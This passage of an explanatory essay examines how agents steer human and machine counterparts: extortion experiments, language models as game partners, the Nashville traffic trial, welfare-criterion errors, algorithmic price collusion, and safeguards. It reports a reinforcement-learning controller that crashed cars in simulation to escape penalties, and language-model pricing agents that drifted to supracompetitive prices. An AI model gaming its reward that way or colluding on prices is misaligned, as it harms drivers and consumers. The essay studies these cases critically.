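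The guarantee also holds only if the representatives stay the same. If Bobbesia expects clashes to be harmless, it may appoint a more aggressive representative than it would have sent with an army. Aliceland's representative might then give way more often, which would leave Aliceland with 0 where it used to get 1 or 2. To keep the improvement safe, the countries would have to choose their representatives as if war were still possible.

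## Testing steering policies on people

Most of the methods so far assume that counterparts pursue their own payoffs, perhaps with some mistakes. People also care about how others treat them, and may give up money to resist a policy they dislike. The attackers in the security games and the drivers at the one-lane bridge departed from exact best responses. Experiments with repeated games, groups and real traffic show more about how and why people do this.

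### How people respond to extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader can enforce a relation between the two players' payoffs that makes constant cooperation the follower's best response. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such policies on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs: strong extortion, mild extortion, strong generosity or mild generosity. The strong programs used the factor of three from the earlier examples of extortion and generosity. The instructions didn't specify whether the partner was a person or a program, or how many rounds there would be.

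Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7% with the generous programs. Money can't explain the difference, because the gain from cooperating is slightly larger against the strong extortioner (0.91 per round) than against the strongly generous program (0.77).

Extortion therefore lowered the extortioner's own earnings too. The extortionate program always earned more than its partner, but its strong version averaged 1.92 per round, compared with the 3.73 it would get from a fully cooperative follower. The strongly generous program averaged 2.37.

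Hilbe and colleagues attribute much of the refusal to fairness. The behaviour that earns a student the most leads to equal payoffs against a generous program but to the most unequal payoffs against an extortioner. More than half the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Refusing was also an effective punishment. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

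Slow learning is another possible explanation. Hilbe and colleagues doubt it, because the generous programs were just as complicated. But the programs weren't equally easy to learn from. The extortioners opened with defection and never cooperated after a round in which the student had defected, so the student had to cooperate first. The generous programs opened with cooperation and sometimes forgave a defection. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected, so ordinary reciprocity could produce much of the gap even among students who felt no resentment.

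### When extortion works

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with the two strong programs and 256 students. Some students knew they faced a computer and others didn't, and the games lasted 60 or 500 rounds. Each of the eight combinations of program, disclosure and game length had 32 students.

The generous program again earned more than the extortioner when students didn't know they were playing a computer, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. Among students who knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but the extortioner earned more when students had 500 rounds to learn. Those students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100, and half the extortioners averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff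 of 3.

The table compares payoffs per round for the strong programs. For the 500-round game, the person's payoff is an estimate based on the payoff relation the program enforces. Wang and colleagues found that the results followed this relation.

| Setting | Program | Program's payoff | Person's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, students not told | Extortionate | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
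| | Generous | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.2 |
| 500 rounds, students told | Extortionate | 2.94 | 1.65 | 4.6 |
| | Generous | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.0 |
| Theory, if the person always cooperates | Extortionate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.6 |
| | Generous | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.0 |

A selfish designer would choose a different program in each setting. A designer who maximises the sum of payoffs or the lowest payoff would choose generosity in both, although its advantage in the sum shrinks from about 2 to 0.4. Neither experiment tested plain tit-for-tat, which gives the follower a much stronger incentive to cooperate than either program does.

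Two studies tested extortion between people. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try extortion, but it works only in games where it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt destroys cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players beat their partners but earned less than generous players over 49 rounds, unless a €10 bonus made up the difference. Their partners retaliated by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. People who punish an extortionate agent may therefore reduce its earnings without making it more cooperative.

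### Letting the agent talk

If people refuse partly because they can't tell what an agent is doing, the agent could explain itself. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm that does this. They began with S++, the best of 25 existing algorithms in their comparison, which works as follows:

1. It computes a set of candidate strategies from the game's payoffs. Some propose a way of sharing the gains and punish departures from it.
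2. It keeps an "aspiration level", the average payoff it has come to expect, and sets aside any strategy that seems unable to reach it.
3. It follows one of the remaining strategies for several rounds, then updates its aspiration level and chooses again.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study with four games, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

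Crandall and colleagues then developed S#, a version that sends its partner messages about the aim of its current strategy, using a fixed list of phrases. It also favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal. They tested S# in three studies with 220 participants. In the last one, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a turn-taking game through a screen that hid their partner's identity. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both when people played with S# and when they played with each other.

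The messages were cheap talk, but in a repeated game a partner can check them against the next move. S# usually did what it announced, and it rarely defected once cooperation had lasted two rounds. Many participants broke their word or defected from established cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the algorithm's success, since it sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

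S# pursues its own payoff and changes strategy as it learns, so the study didn't test a fixed commitment. But the results suggest that a designer with a good conditional policy should let the agent tell its counterparts what the policy is.

### Language models as partners

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested free conversation in a laboratory experiment. The 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Participants played seven games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round.

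| Partner | Conversation | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

Tit-for-tat best describes the model's play under all three conditions. With these payoffs, cooperating in every round is the best response to tit-for-tat if the chance of another round is at least 35%. Always defecting against it would earn an expected 105 points per game, compared with 150 for always cooperating. So a follower who knew the policy would have cooperated with or without conversation. Without conversation, participants cooperated only half the time, which is strong evidence that a good conditional policy isn't enough if people have to discover it for themselves.

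One conversation before the game produced almost all of the effect. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversation added little because the model opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the participant had nearly always defected first.

People also seemed to treat the model differently from a person. When they could talk before every round, their most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against the model it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat disappeared. If people do stop reciprocating, a selfish agent could win their trust and then exploit it. The evidence that they stop is indirect, because the model defected so rarely that unconditional and conditional cooperators mostly behaved alike. However, participants carried out their threats to punish only about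 half the time when their partner did defect.

The experiment varied the conversation and the partner but not the model's policy, so it can't show how people would respond to an agent that used the same friendly conversation to ask for a larger share.

### What changes when people know

Telling people that their partner is a machine can help or hinder the designer. Anwar and Georgalos cite 2025 experiments by Dvorak et al., Engel et al., and von Schenk et al. in which cooperation fell when participants knew they faced an AI. They also describe a 2021 study by Karpus et al. in which participants expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

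In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students who knew they were playing a computer resisted extortion less, as they were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. A plausible explanation is that people feel less need to be fair to a machine or to demand fairness from it. If so, telling people they are playing a machine would hurt policies that depend on goodwill and help those that depend on incentives, including exploitative ones.

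Conversation may offset the loss of goodwill. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants who could talk before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with a person. The difference was borderline significant overall and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Niszczota and colleagues found in 2025 that communication also increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games. Crandall and colleagues' main results don't help answer this question, because their participants didn't know when they were playing S#.

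### Agents placed in human groups

An agent in a group can influence people who never deal with it directly. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a public goods game, in which people could benefit their neighbours at a cost to themselves. They placed 1,024 people in 64 networks and added bots to some of the networks. Cooperation in such groups usually declines over time. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, although each bot had information only about its own part of the network. This worked better than other uses of bots they tried.

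The shape of a network may affect cooperation less than people's ability to change it. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) put groups of 24 people in five fixed networks, from separate cliques to random connections. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

A designer can also train an agent to suggest connections instead of programming its rules by hand. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), McKee and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train such an agent to support cooperation. Both approaches give the agent more power than the buyer has in the purchasing game. An agent that influences who deals with whom partly changes the game, so these results apply best to online platforms and other systems that already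 introduce participants to each other.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The largest test took place on a public highway. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES project ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues in ordinary morning traffic on Interstate 24, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The project aimed to smooth stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it moves back through traffic.

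The main article on the trial, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes a control system with two layers. A central planner sent each car a target speed based on live traffic data. Software in each car then adjusted the cruise control using the car's own sensors.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained one of the controllers. Early versions rewarded the car only for saving its own fuel and driving smoothly. In simulation, the cars crashed to escape penalties or left huge gaps, and even when a car saved fuel, traffic as a whole didn't. The next version also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind the controlled car, which raised the simulated fuel economy of the whole group by 20%. In free-flowing traffic, however, the controller designed for congestion saved about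 25% in fuel by slowing everyone down by about 28%, so the final system switched to another controller above 60 miles per hour.

The other drivers' response was simple. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, use a standard formula for it:

acceleration = a × (speed of the car ahead − own speed) / gap² + b × (V(gap) − own speed),

where V(gap) is the driver's preferred speed at that distance from the car ahead, and a and b set the strength of each reaction. The drivers behind an automated car slow down because the car ahead does. The automated car doesn't reward or punish them, and, as in routing, they don't have to know its policy. The designer can predict their response from how people follow other cars, without knowing where they are going or how much they value their time.

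Hayat and colleagues measured the effect of a single automated Toyota on one traffic wave. Their controller aimed for the recent average speed of the car ahead, so that the Toyota could drive steadily while that car sped up and slowed down. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle nearby. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres in front of the Toyota and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, which is 52% lower. The waves started to reappear about 600 metres behind the Toyota. Over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5% higher than in front.

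Comparing the cars in front of the automated car with those behind it doesn't rule out that the wave was already fading. Hayat and colleagues partly address this by showing that the wave continued in a lane with no automated car, but their evidence comes from only one automated car and one wave.

For the fleet as a whole, CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) states that the project's goal was to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* states that the cars, about 5% of traffic, reduced fuel use for all vehicles, but does not give the size of the reduction. In one of Jang and colleagues' simulations, based on congestion recorded on the same highway, fuel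 economy improved by 9.1% when 4% of cars used the controller.

The trial is good evidence that a few cars can calm the traffic close behind them. It provides little evidence about whether drivers would change routes in response to a fleet's commitment, because no driver in the trial faced that choice.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest how a designer could test a policy before deploying it. The designer should first write down what the model predicts people will do, and then randomly assign participants either to the agent or to a baseline without it. In the baseline, a person or the existing system takes the agent's place. A third group could face an agent with a simpler policy, to separate the effect of the policy from that of having an agent at all. The designer then needs four measurements:

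1. **Welfare against the baseline.** This is the average value of W with the agent minus its average value without it, including everyone's payoffs that belong in W. Hilbe and colleagues compared programs with each other but had no group of human pairs, so their results can't show whether either program improved on ordinary human play.
2. **The share of people who respond as intended.** An average can hide two very different groups. In the last ten rounds against extortion, fewer than 14% of Hilbe and colleagues' students cooperated every time, while a third never did.
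3. **People's losses.** The designer should compare each person's payoff with what their best response would have earned and with the baseline. Students facing the strong extortioner earned 1.28 per round when they could have had 1.91.
4. **Whether the effect lasts.** Some participants should know from the start that they face a machine, and others should find out partway through. The test should also run long enough for people to learn. Among students who knew about the computer, extortion and generosity earned the program about the same over 60 rounds, but extortion earned more over 500.

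The third measurement matters even when total welfare hardly changes. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger players earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 if they weren't, while their weaker partners earned 16.1 and 22.1 respectively. With an extortionate stronger player, the pair's total was only 1 cent lower, but the weaker player earned 6 cents less. The players chose their own behaviour, so some of the difference may reflect other differences between those who chose extortion and those who didn't.

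The test also needs enough people. In Wang and colleagues' 500-round games, informed students cooperated 68.4% of the time against the extortionate program and 64.5% against the generous one, which was not a significant difference. With only 32 people in each group and wide variation between them, the true cooperation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points higher against the generous program to 18 points higher against the extortionate one. If individual cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, as they did against the generous program, a test needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

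People on a road or a trading platform affect each other, so randomly assigning individuals to the policy doesn't give a clean comparison. The designer can instead switch the policy on and off for randomly chosen periods, leave gaps between them for its effects to fade, and compare whole periods.

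## When the welfare criterion is wrong

If the welfare criterion W ranks outcomes wrongly, a larger response margin or a more credible commitment only makes a bad outcome more certain.

A designer can get W wrong in three ways. W may leave people out, for example by counting only the buyer and the supplier when making custom parts pollutes a river and harms people downstream. It may weigh people wrongly, for example by valuing a dollar equally for a rich buyer and a struggling supplier. Or it may mismeasure what is good for them, for example by counting the supplier's income but not the night shifts it takes to earn it.

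### How much a small error can cost

Small errors in W do limited damage. Suppose W differs from the true criterion V by at most e at every outcome. Let p₁ be the policy that maximises W and p₂ the policy that maximises V. The follower's response to a policy does not depend on the designer's criterion, so we can write W(p) and V(p) for the values of W and V after the follower responds to p.

1. V(p₁) ≥ W(p₁) − e, because the criteria differ by at most e.
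2. W(p₁) ≥ W(p₂), because p₁ maximises W.
3. W(p₂) ≥ V(p₂) − e, again because the criteria differ by at most e.

Together these give V(p₁) ≥ V(p₂) − 2e, so the designer loses at most 2e by using the wrong criterion. The loss can equal 2e. If W assigns 2.5 to each of two policies whose true values are 2 and 3, then e is 0.5, and a designer who happens to pick the worse policy loses 1.

The bound also implies that if one policy leads another by more than 2e according to W, it really is better. In the purchasing game, committing to D gives a total of 3 and committing to U gives 2, so D is the right choice as long as e is below 0.5. For example, if the designer's estimate of each player's payoff could be off by 0.2, the total could be off by 0.4, which isn't enough to reverse the ranking.

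### Why the bound doesn't help when someone is missing

Suppose custom parts impose a loss of c on an outsider and standard parts impose none. The true total at (D, R) is then 3 − c, while the total at (U, L) is still 2. If c is more than 1, steering the supplier to (D, R) is worse than not steering. If c is 3, the true total at (D, R) is 0, as bad as the worst cell in the original table.

The 2e bound still holds in this case, but it is useless. The error at (D, R) is c, so the designer must know c to calculate the bound, and a designer who knew c would have put it into W. The errors a designer can estimate are mostly about people already in the model. Small harms to people outside it can also add up, since a loss of 0.001 for each of 10,000 people totals 10.

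Third parties are easy to overlook because only the welfare criterion needs to include them. The designer models the supplier to predict its response, and a model can do that perfectly without including someone who lives downstream, because that person makes no move in the game.

### Weights and measurements

Errors in the weights are less dangerous in the purchasing game if the buyer commits to always playing D. Moving from (U, L) to (D, R) is a Pareto improvement, so W rises for any positive weights on the two players. The selfish buyer's policy of p = 1/2 is more sensitive to the weights because it gives the buyer 2.5 and the supplier 0.5. That is worse than no steering if the supplier's payoff should get more than three times the weight of the buyer's.

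If W mismeasures payoffs, even an apparent Pareto improvement can leave someone worse off. Suppose custom parts require night shifts that lower the supplier's payoff by 0.5, and W omits this loss. The supplier actually gets 0.5 at (D, R), compared with 1 at (U, L). Steering still raises the sum, to 2.5, but it reduces the lowest payoff from 1 to 0.5.

The supplier's behaviour doesn't reveal this error. Once the buyer has committed to D, making standard parts would earn the supplier nothing, so it makes custom parts even if it hates the night shifts. A follower's choices show only which response it prefers under the policy it faces. To learn whether it would have preferred a different policy, the designer has to ask it, or compare how followers fare with and without the agent.

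Designers often mismeasure welfare by choosing whatever is easiest to count. For example, a designer who counted only fuel would have approved of the simulated controller from the Nashville highway project that saved fuel in free-flowing traffic by slowing everyone down.

### Two bidders and a missing seller

Littman and Stone give an example in which cooperation between the players comes entirely at someone else's expense. Two bidders meet in a daily auction of two items, each worth $4 to either bidder. Bidding on each item starts at $1 and stops at $3. If only one bidder bids on an item, that bidder pays $1. If both bid on it, the price rises to $3 and the winner is random.

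Each bidder can bid on one item, a different one for each, or on both. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Littman and Stone don't list the seller's revenue, but it follows from the prices:

| What the bidders do | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bids on one item | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Only bidder 1 bids on both | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Both bid on both | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

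If W counts only the bidders, holding back raises welfare from 2 to 6. A designer could give the agent a tit-for-tat policy that bids on one item as long as the other bidder does the same. This would work on almost anyone, because holding back is a best response for a bidder with a discount factor of at least 0.2, while the usual prisoner's dilemma requires at least 2/3.

The total is 8 in every row, because both items always go to someone who values them at $4 and the price only affects how that total is split between the seller and the bidders. The policy that "restores cooperation" moves $4 a day from the seller to the bidders without increasing the total. Littman and Stone write that coordinated restraint in real spectrum auctions can bring "substantial benefits to all participants", which is true only if "participants" excludes the seller. The seller in those auctions was the US government,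 which took in more than $16 billion from the one that ended in January 2001.

A designer who adds the seller to W can still weigh the seller's interests wrongly. With the seller included, the lowest payoff is 2 if the bidders hold back and 1 if they compete, so holding back is better by the egalitarian criterion, although the sum of payoffs is the same either way. This assumes that the seller is a single person with $6. If the seller is a government, the money belongs to millions of taxpayers, and the bidders may be large telephone companies.

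### Algorithms that lead prices up

A designer can easily make the same mistake with a pricing agent. If the designer counts only the sellers' welfare, low prices look like mutual defection, and an agent that leads its rivals to raise prices looks like a good leader. The harm is usually greater than in the auction, because some customers stop buying when prices rise, which lowers total welfare as well.

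An agent can lead a competitor to keep prices high without threatening it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied two sellers whose customers buy from whoever is cheaper and will pay up to 1. Production costs nothing, and competition in a single round pushes the price almost to zero. One seller uses any no-regret learning algorithm. The other draws its price from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to the learner. Both can then earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue.

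This works because the learner gains nothing by undercutting the fixed seller. Suppose the fixed seller's price is random, never falls below 0.37, and exceeds any higher amount x with probability 0.37/x. The learner makes the sale 74% of the time if it charges 0.5 and 37% of the time if it charges just under 1, but it earns 0.37 on average either way. A tiny change to the distribution makes the high price strictly better, so the learner settles there. The fixed seller also earns about 0.37 on average, from sales it makes when its price is lower, and customers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that sellers can reach at least this fraction of the monopoly price.

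The fixed seller is the leader here, even if its program enters the market second. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that without such a leader, if both sellers use common no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights, prices in this model converge to the competitive level.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling this collusion because the learner prices competitively and only the leader does not. Hartline agrees that the outcome is harmful, and adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller who manipulates the market from one who just prices naively. For a designer, this puts the responsibility on the leader, because the learner would have competed if the leader had let it.

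Threats make the effect larger. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse a firm that commits to an algorithm that can react to a rival's price before the rival can change it. The rival cares only about current profits, so it can't take part in ordinary collusion. In the extreme case of instant reaction and full commitment, the firm charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise undercuts the rival in whatever way is most profitable. The rival therefore earns the most by charging 2.15.

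The table shows their example. The consumers' gain follows from the demand formula that Brown and MacKay use.

| | Prices (fast firm, rival) | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit | Consumers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Fast, committed algorithm | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2.94 |
| Full collusion | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

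If W counts only the two firms, the algorithm raises it from 1.50 to 1.97, and the follower is slightly better off too. If W also counts consumers, the algorithm lowers it by 0.81, to below its level under a cartel. Commitment without the speed advantage does much less harm, with prices of 1.14 and 1.05. The rival doesn't have to understand the algorithm, since a rival using a learning rule quickly reached the same outcome in Brown and MacKay's simulations.

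Language models can become price leaders without anyone designing them to. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four low-cost models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit and gave it the number of firms, the cost per unit and the range of allowed prices, without mentioning undercutting or coordination. In each round, a model received all four firms' prices from the last 20 rounds and its own sales and profits. The models couldn't communicate. When all four firms ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT model captured none of it because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which was even worse for customers.

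In mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to new undercuts by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. It was acting as a well-meaning leader might, earning less so that the others could earn more. It often used the language of cooperation in its notes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

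Under Lee's demand formula, if the four firms succeed in moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by 0.48 per round and the consumers' gain falls by 0.66.

Other learning algorithms do discover punishments. In 36% of the simulations in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), reinforcement learners reached high prices that punishments made self-sustaining. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that banning such punishments would not guarantee competitive prices.

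A lawsuit also alleges this kind of leadership in real markets, according to Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026). It claims that Amazon's algorithm matched rivals' discounts to the penny but never undercut them, and raised its prices when they did. The rivals' algorithms allegedly learned that discounts reduced their margins without increasing sales.

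### What the law reaches

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers price-fixing in the US, prohibits only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that parallel behaviour by competitors isn't enough to prove an agreement. In that case, hotel guests allege that Atlantic City casinos sent current, non-public data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, and that 90% of the time they charged the rate it recommended. A lower court had dismissed the complaint because it saw no agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit revived the case in July 2026, holding that the allegations were enough to support one.

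It was the first federal appeals court to let such claims go forward, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging distinction between such cases. Claims of an agreement may survive if competitors pool sensitive non-public data for the algorithm to use, and fail if they don't.

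The US government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, draws a similar line. According to Glad's May 2026 Justice Department speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a monitor. The settlement doesn't ban pricing algorithms. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that several states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

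None of this clearly covers an agent that, acting alone, gets its rivals to raise their prices. Such an agent may use only public prices and agree to nothing, so a court would find no shared data or agreement. Other laws may apply, but a designer can't assume that a lawful policy is harmless. For a pricing agent, it is safer to include the customers in W from the start.

### Disagreement about what is good

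People who agree on the facts and on whom to include may still rank outcomes differently. For example, (U, R) and (D, R) are equally good by the sum of payoffs, but (U, R) leaves the supplier with nothing.

Traffic routing creates a sharper conflict. In the example with two roads, a company that controls half the cars and sends them down the long road shortens the average trip without lengthening anyone's. But this also creates a gap of 1/2 between its passengers' travel times and those of the other drivers. Whether the result is an improvement depends on which the designer cares about: the average trip, the longest trip or the gap.

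The passengers could also object that any one of them would halve their travel time by taking the short road. The company can't solve this by rotating its cars, because it needs the whole fleet on the long road. If it controlled all the traffic, it could give everyone an average travel time of 3/4 by having them take turns on the two roads. Because it controls only half, it has to compensate its passengers with lower fares or risk losing them to a company that takes the short road. If enough of them leave, the benefit to everyone else disappears.

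Disagreement between developers over the welfare criterion can do more damage than any single criterion. Suppose two agents can choose between a plan that gives them 5 and 1 and a plan that gives them 2 each, and both get nothing if they choose different plans. An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs insists on the first plan, which totals 6 rather than 4, while an agent that maximises the lowest payoff insists on the second. If each punishes the other for what it sees as unfairness, both get 0, the worst outcome under both criteria.

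*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) shows in experiments that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail in games like this, where there are several competing cooperative outcomes. Policies that could adapt to more than one idea of fairness cooperated significantly more. But an agent willing to accept several criteria gives its counterpart a reason to claim whichever one favors the counterpart most.

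Voting is another way to choose between criteria. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, players report their preferences before each round, and a voting rule turns the reports into the leader's objective. They leave open whether the leader can get players to report truthfully. Because only players vote, the result doesn't account for the interests of anyone outside the game. If two bidders voted on W, for example, both would leave out the seller.

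### Steering people without their agreement

Most followers never agree to an agent's policy. The supplier doesn't choose the buyer's software, and drivers don't choose how a fleet routes its cars.

One argument for steering them anyway is that a deployed agent influences others whatever it does. A buyer that always plays U leads the supplier to make standard parts, just as playing D leads it to make custom ones, and ignoring this influence doesn't remove it. Steering also leaves the follower with every action it had before. And requiring everyone to agree would let a few people, including those who profit from the existing problem, block a change that helps thousands.

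The main argument for asking people is that it provides information as well as permission. The resident downstream would mention the river, and the supplier would mention the night shifts. A designer who doesn't ask relies on W being right, with nobody to correct it. Power is also a concern, because a company with a quarter of a city's cars can change everyone's commute according to its own idea of welfare, and the people affected can't vote it out.

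A counterpart can also be exploited while keeping all its options. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a follower facing extortion can still cooperate or defect, but the leader has set the consequences of each choice. Agents that shape how others learn can push a counterpart's payoff even lower, below what it could have guaranteed itself.

How much agreement the designer needs should therefore depend on who the policy makes worse off. In the two-road example, the other drivers only gain, and asking thousands of them would be impractical. The passengers take the slow trips and already have a contract with the company, so the company can tell them about the policy and offer a fare that makes the slower trip worthwhile. If a designer avoids asking people who would be worse off and are easy to reach, the designer probably expects them to refuse.

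### Testing the safeguards

Several safeguards could limit the damage from a wrong criterion. The earlier examples show how well each of them works.

**No follower worse off.** The designer could reject any policy that leaves a follower worse off than it would be without steering. In the purchasing game, this rule permits D and rules out the selfish buyer's p = 1/2. But it also permits Brown and MacKay's coercive algorithm, which raises the rival's profit from 0.75 to 0.76, even though the consumers' gain falls by more than half. To protect third parties such as these consumers, the rule would have to cover everyone affected, and the designer would have to know who they are.

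A version that covers everyone can also be too strict. It would block a routing policy that saves a thousand drivers ten minutes each but delays one driver by a minute, unless someone compensates that driver. In the auction, the rule is correct to block the policy, because the total is fixed and repaying the seller would use up everything the bidders had gained.

**Least regret.** A designer who is unsure which criterion is right can list several, calculate how far each policy falls short of the best one under each criterion, and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the purchasing game, D has no shortfall by either the sum or the lowest payoff, so the designer picks D. If the list also includes the buyer's own payoff, D falls short by 0.5 on that criterion, and the designer picks p = 0.75 instead, which falls short by 0.25 on both the buyer's payoff and the lowest payoff.

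The method can also handle an outsider whose loss is uncertain. Suppose the designer knows only that c is between 0 and some upper limit. Not steering loses at most 1, when c is 0, while steering loses at most the upper limit minus 1. If the designer must choose one or the other, it should steer only if the limit is below 2.

The designer's loss is guaranteed to be no larger than the chosen policy's largest shortfall, but only if the true criterion is on the list. The choice of policy also depends on the units, because a criterion measured in cents has shortfalls a hundred times as large as the same criterion in dollars and will dominate the comparison.

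Publishing the policy gives people the designer forgot a chance to come forward, and sometimes to protect themselves. If the seller in the auction learned that the bidders were holding back, it could start the bidding at $3. It would then receive $6 even if each bidder wanted only one item, and holding back would gain the bidders nothing.

But disclosure doesn't stop a harmful policy that works on people who know about it. Extortion, for example, still works because cooperating is the best response even for a follower who has read the policy. In pricing, disclosure can make things worse. Brown and MacKay's main model assumes the rival knows exactly how the algorithm will react, so publishing the rule could help the firm coerce its rival. Customers and regulators have more reason to see a pricing rule than competitors do, and showing it to a regulator in confidence may be better than publishing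 it.

### Keeping the power to revise

The remaining safeguard is to change the policy when it turns out to be harmful. This doesn't require the designer to foresee every error, but it conflicts with the commitment that makes steering work. A supplier who thinks the buyer may abandon D has less reason to make custom parts.

The response margin determines how much freedom the agent can keep. Suppose the supplier must choose what to make before it knows whether the buyer will switch to U, and let s be the chance of a switch. If the buyer has committed to D, the supplier gets 1 − s from custom parts and s from standard parts. Custom parts remain a best response as long as s is at most one half, so the buyer can keep up to a 50% chance of switching before the supplier stops cooperating.

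A mixed commitment leaves less room for the buyer to switch to U. If the response margin is m, the supplier gains m on average from making custom parts when the policy stays in place and loses 1 when the buyer switches. Custom parts are still a best response if (1 − s)m ≥ s, where s is the probability of a switch, so s can be at most m/(1 + m).

The buyer can raise this limit by promising to pay the supplier compensation of k if the buyer switches after the supplier has made custom parts. The supplier's loss from a switch then falls to 1 − k, and the limit becomes m/(m + 1 − k).

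| Probability of D | Response margin | Highest chance of switching | With compensation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |

The selfish buyer's optimal policy, p = 1/2, leaves no room for correction, because even a slight suspicion that the buyer might switch makes standard parts the better choice for the supplier. A designer who chooses D loses none of the total payoff and has the most freedom to fix a mistake. Compensation is also easier to administer with D, because any U is then a revision, whereas under a mixed policy the supplier couldn't tell a revision from an unlucky draw.

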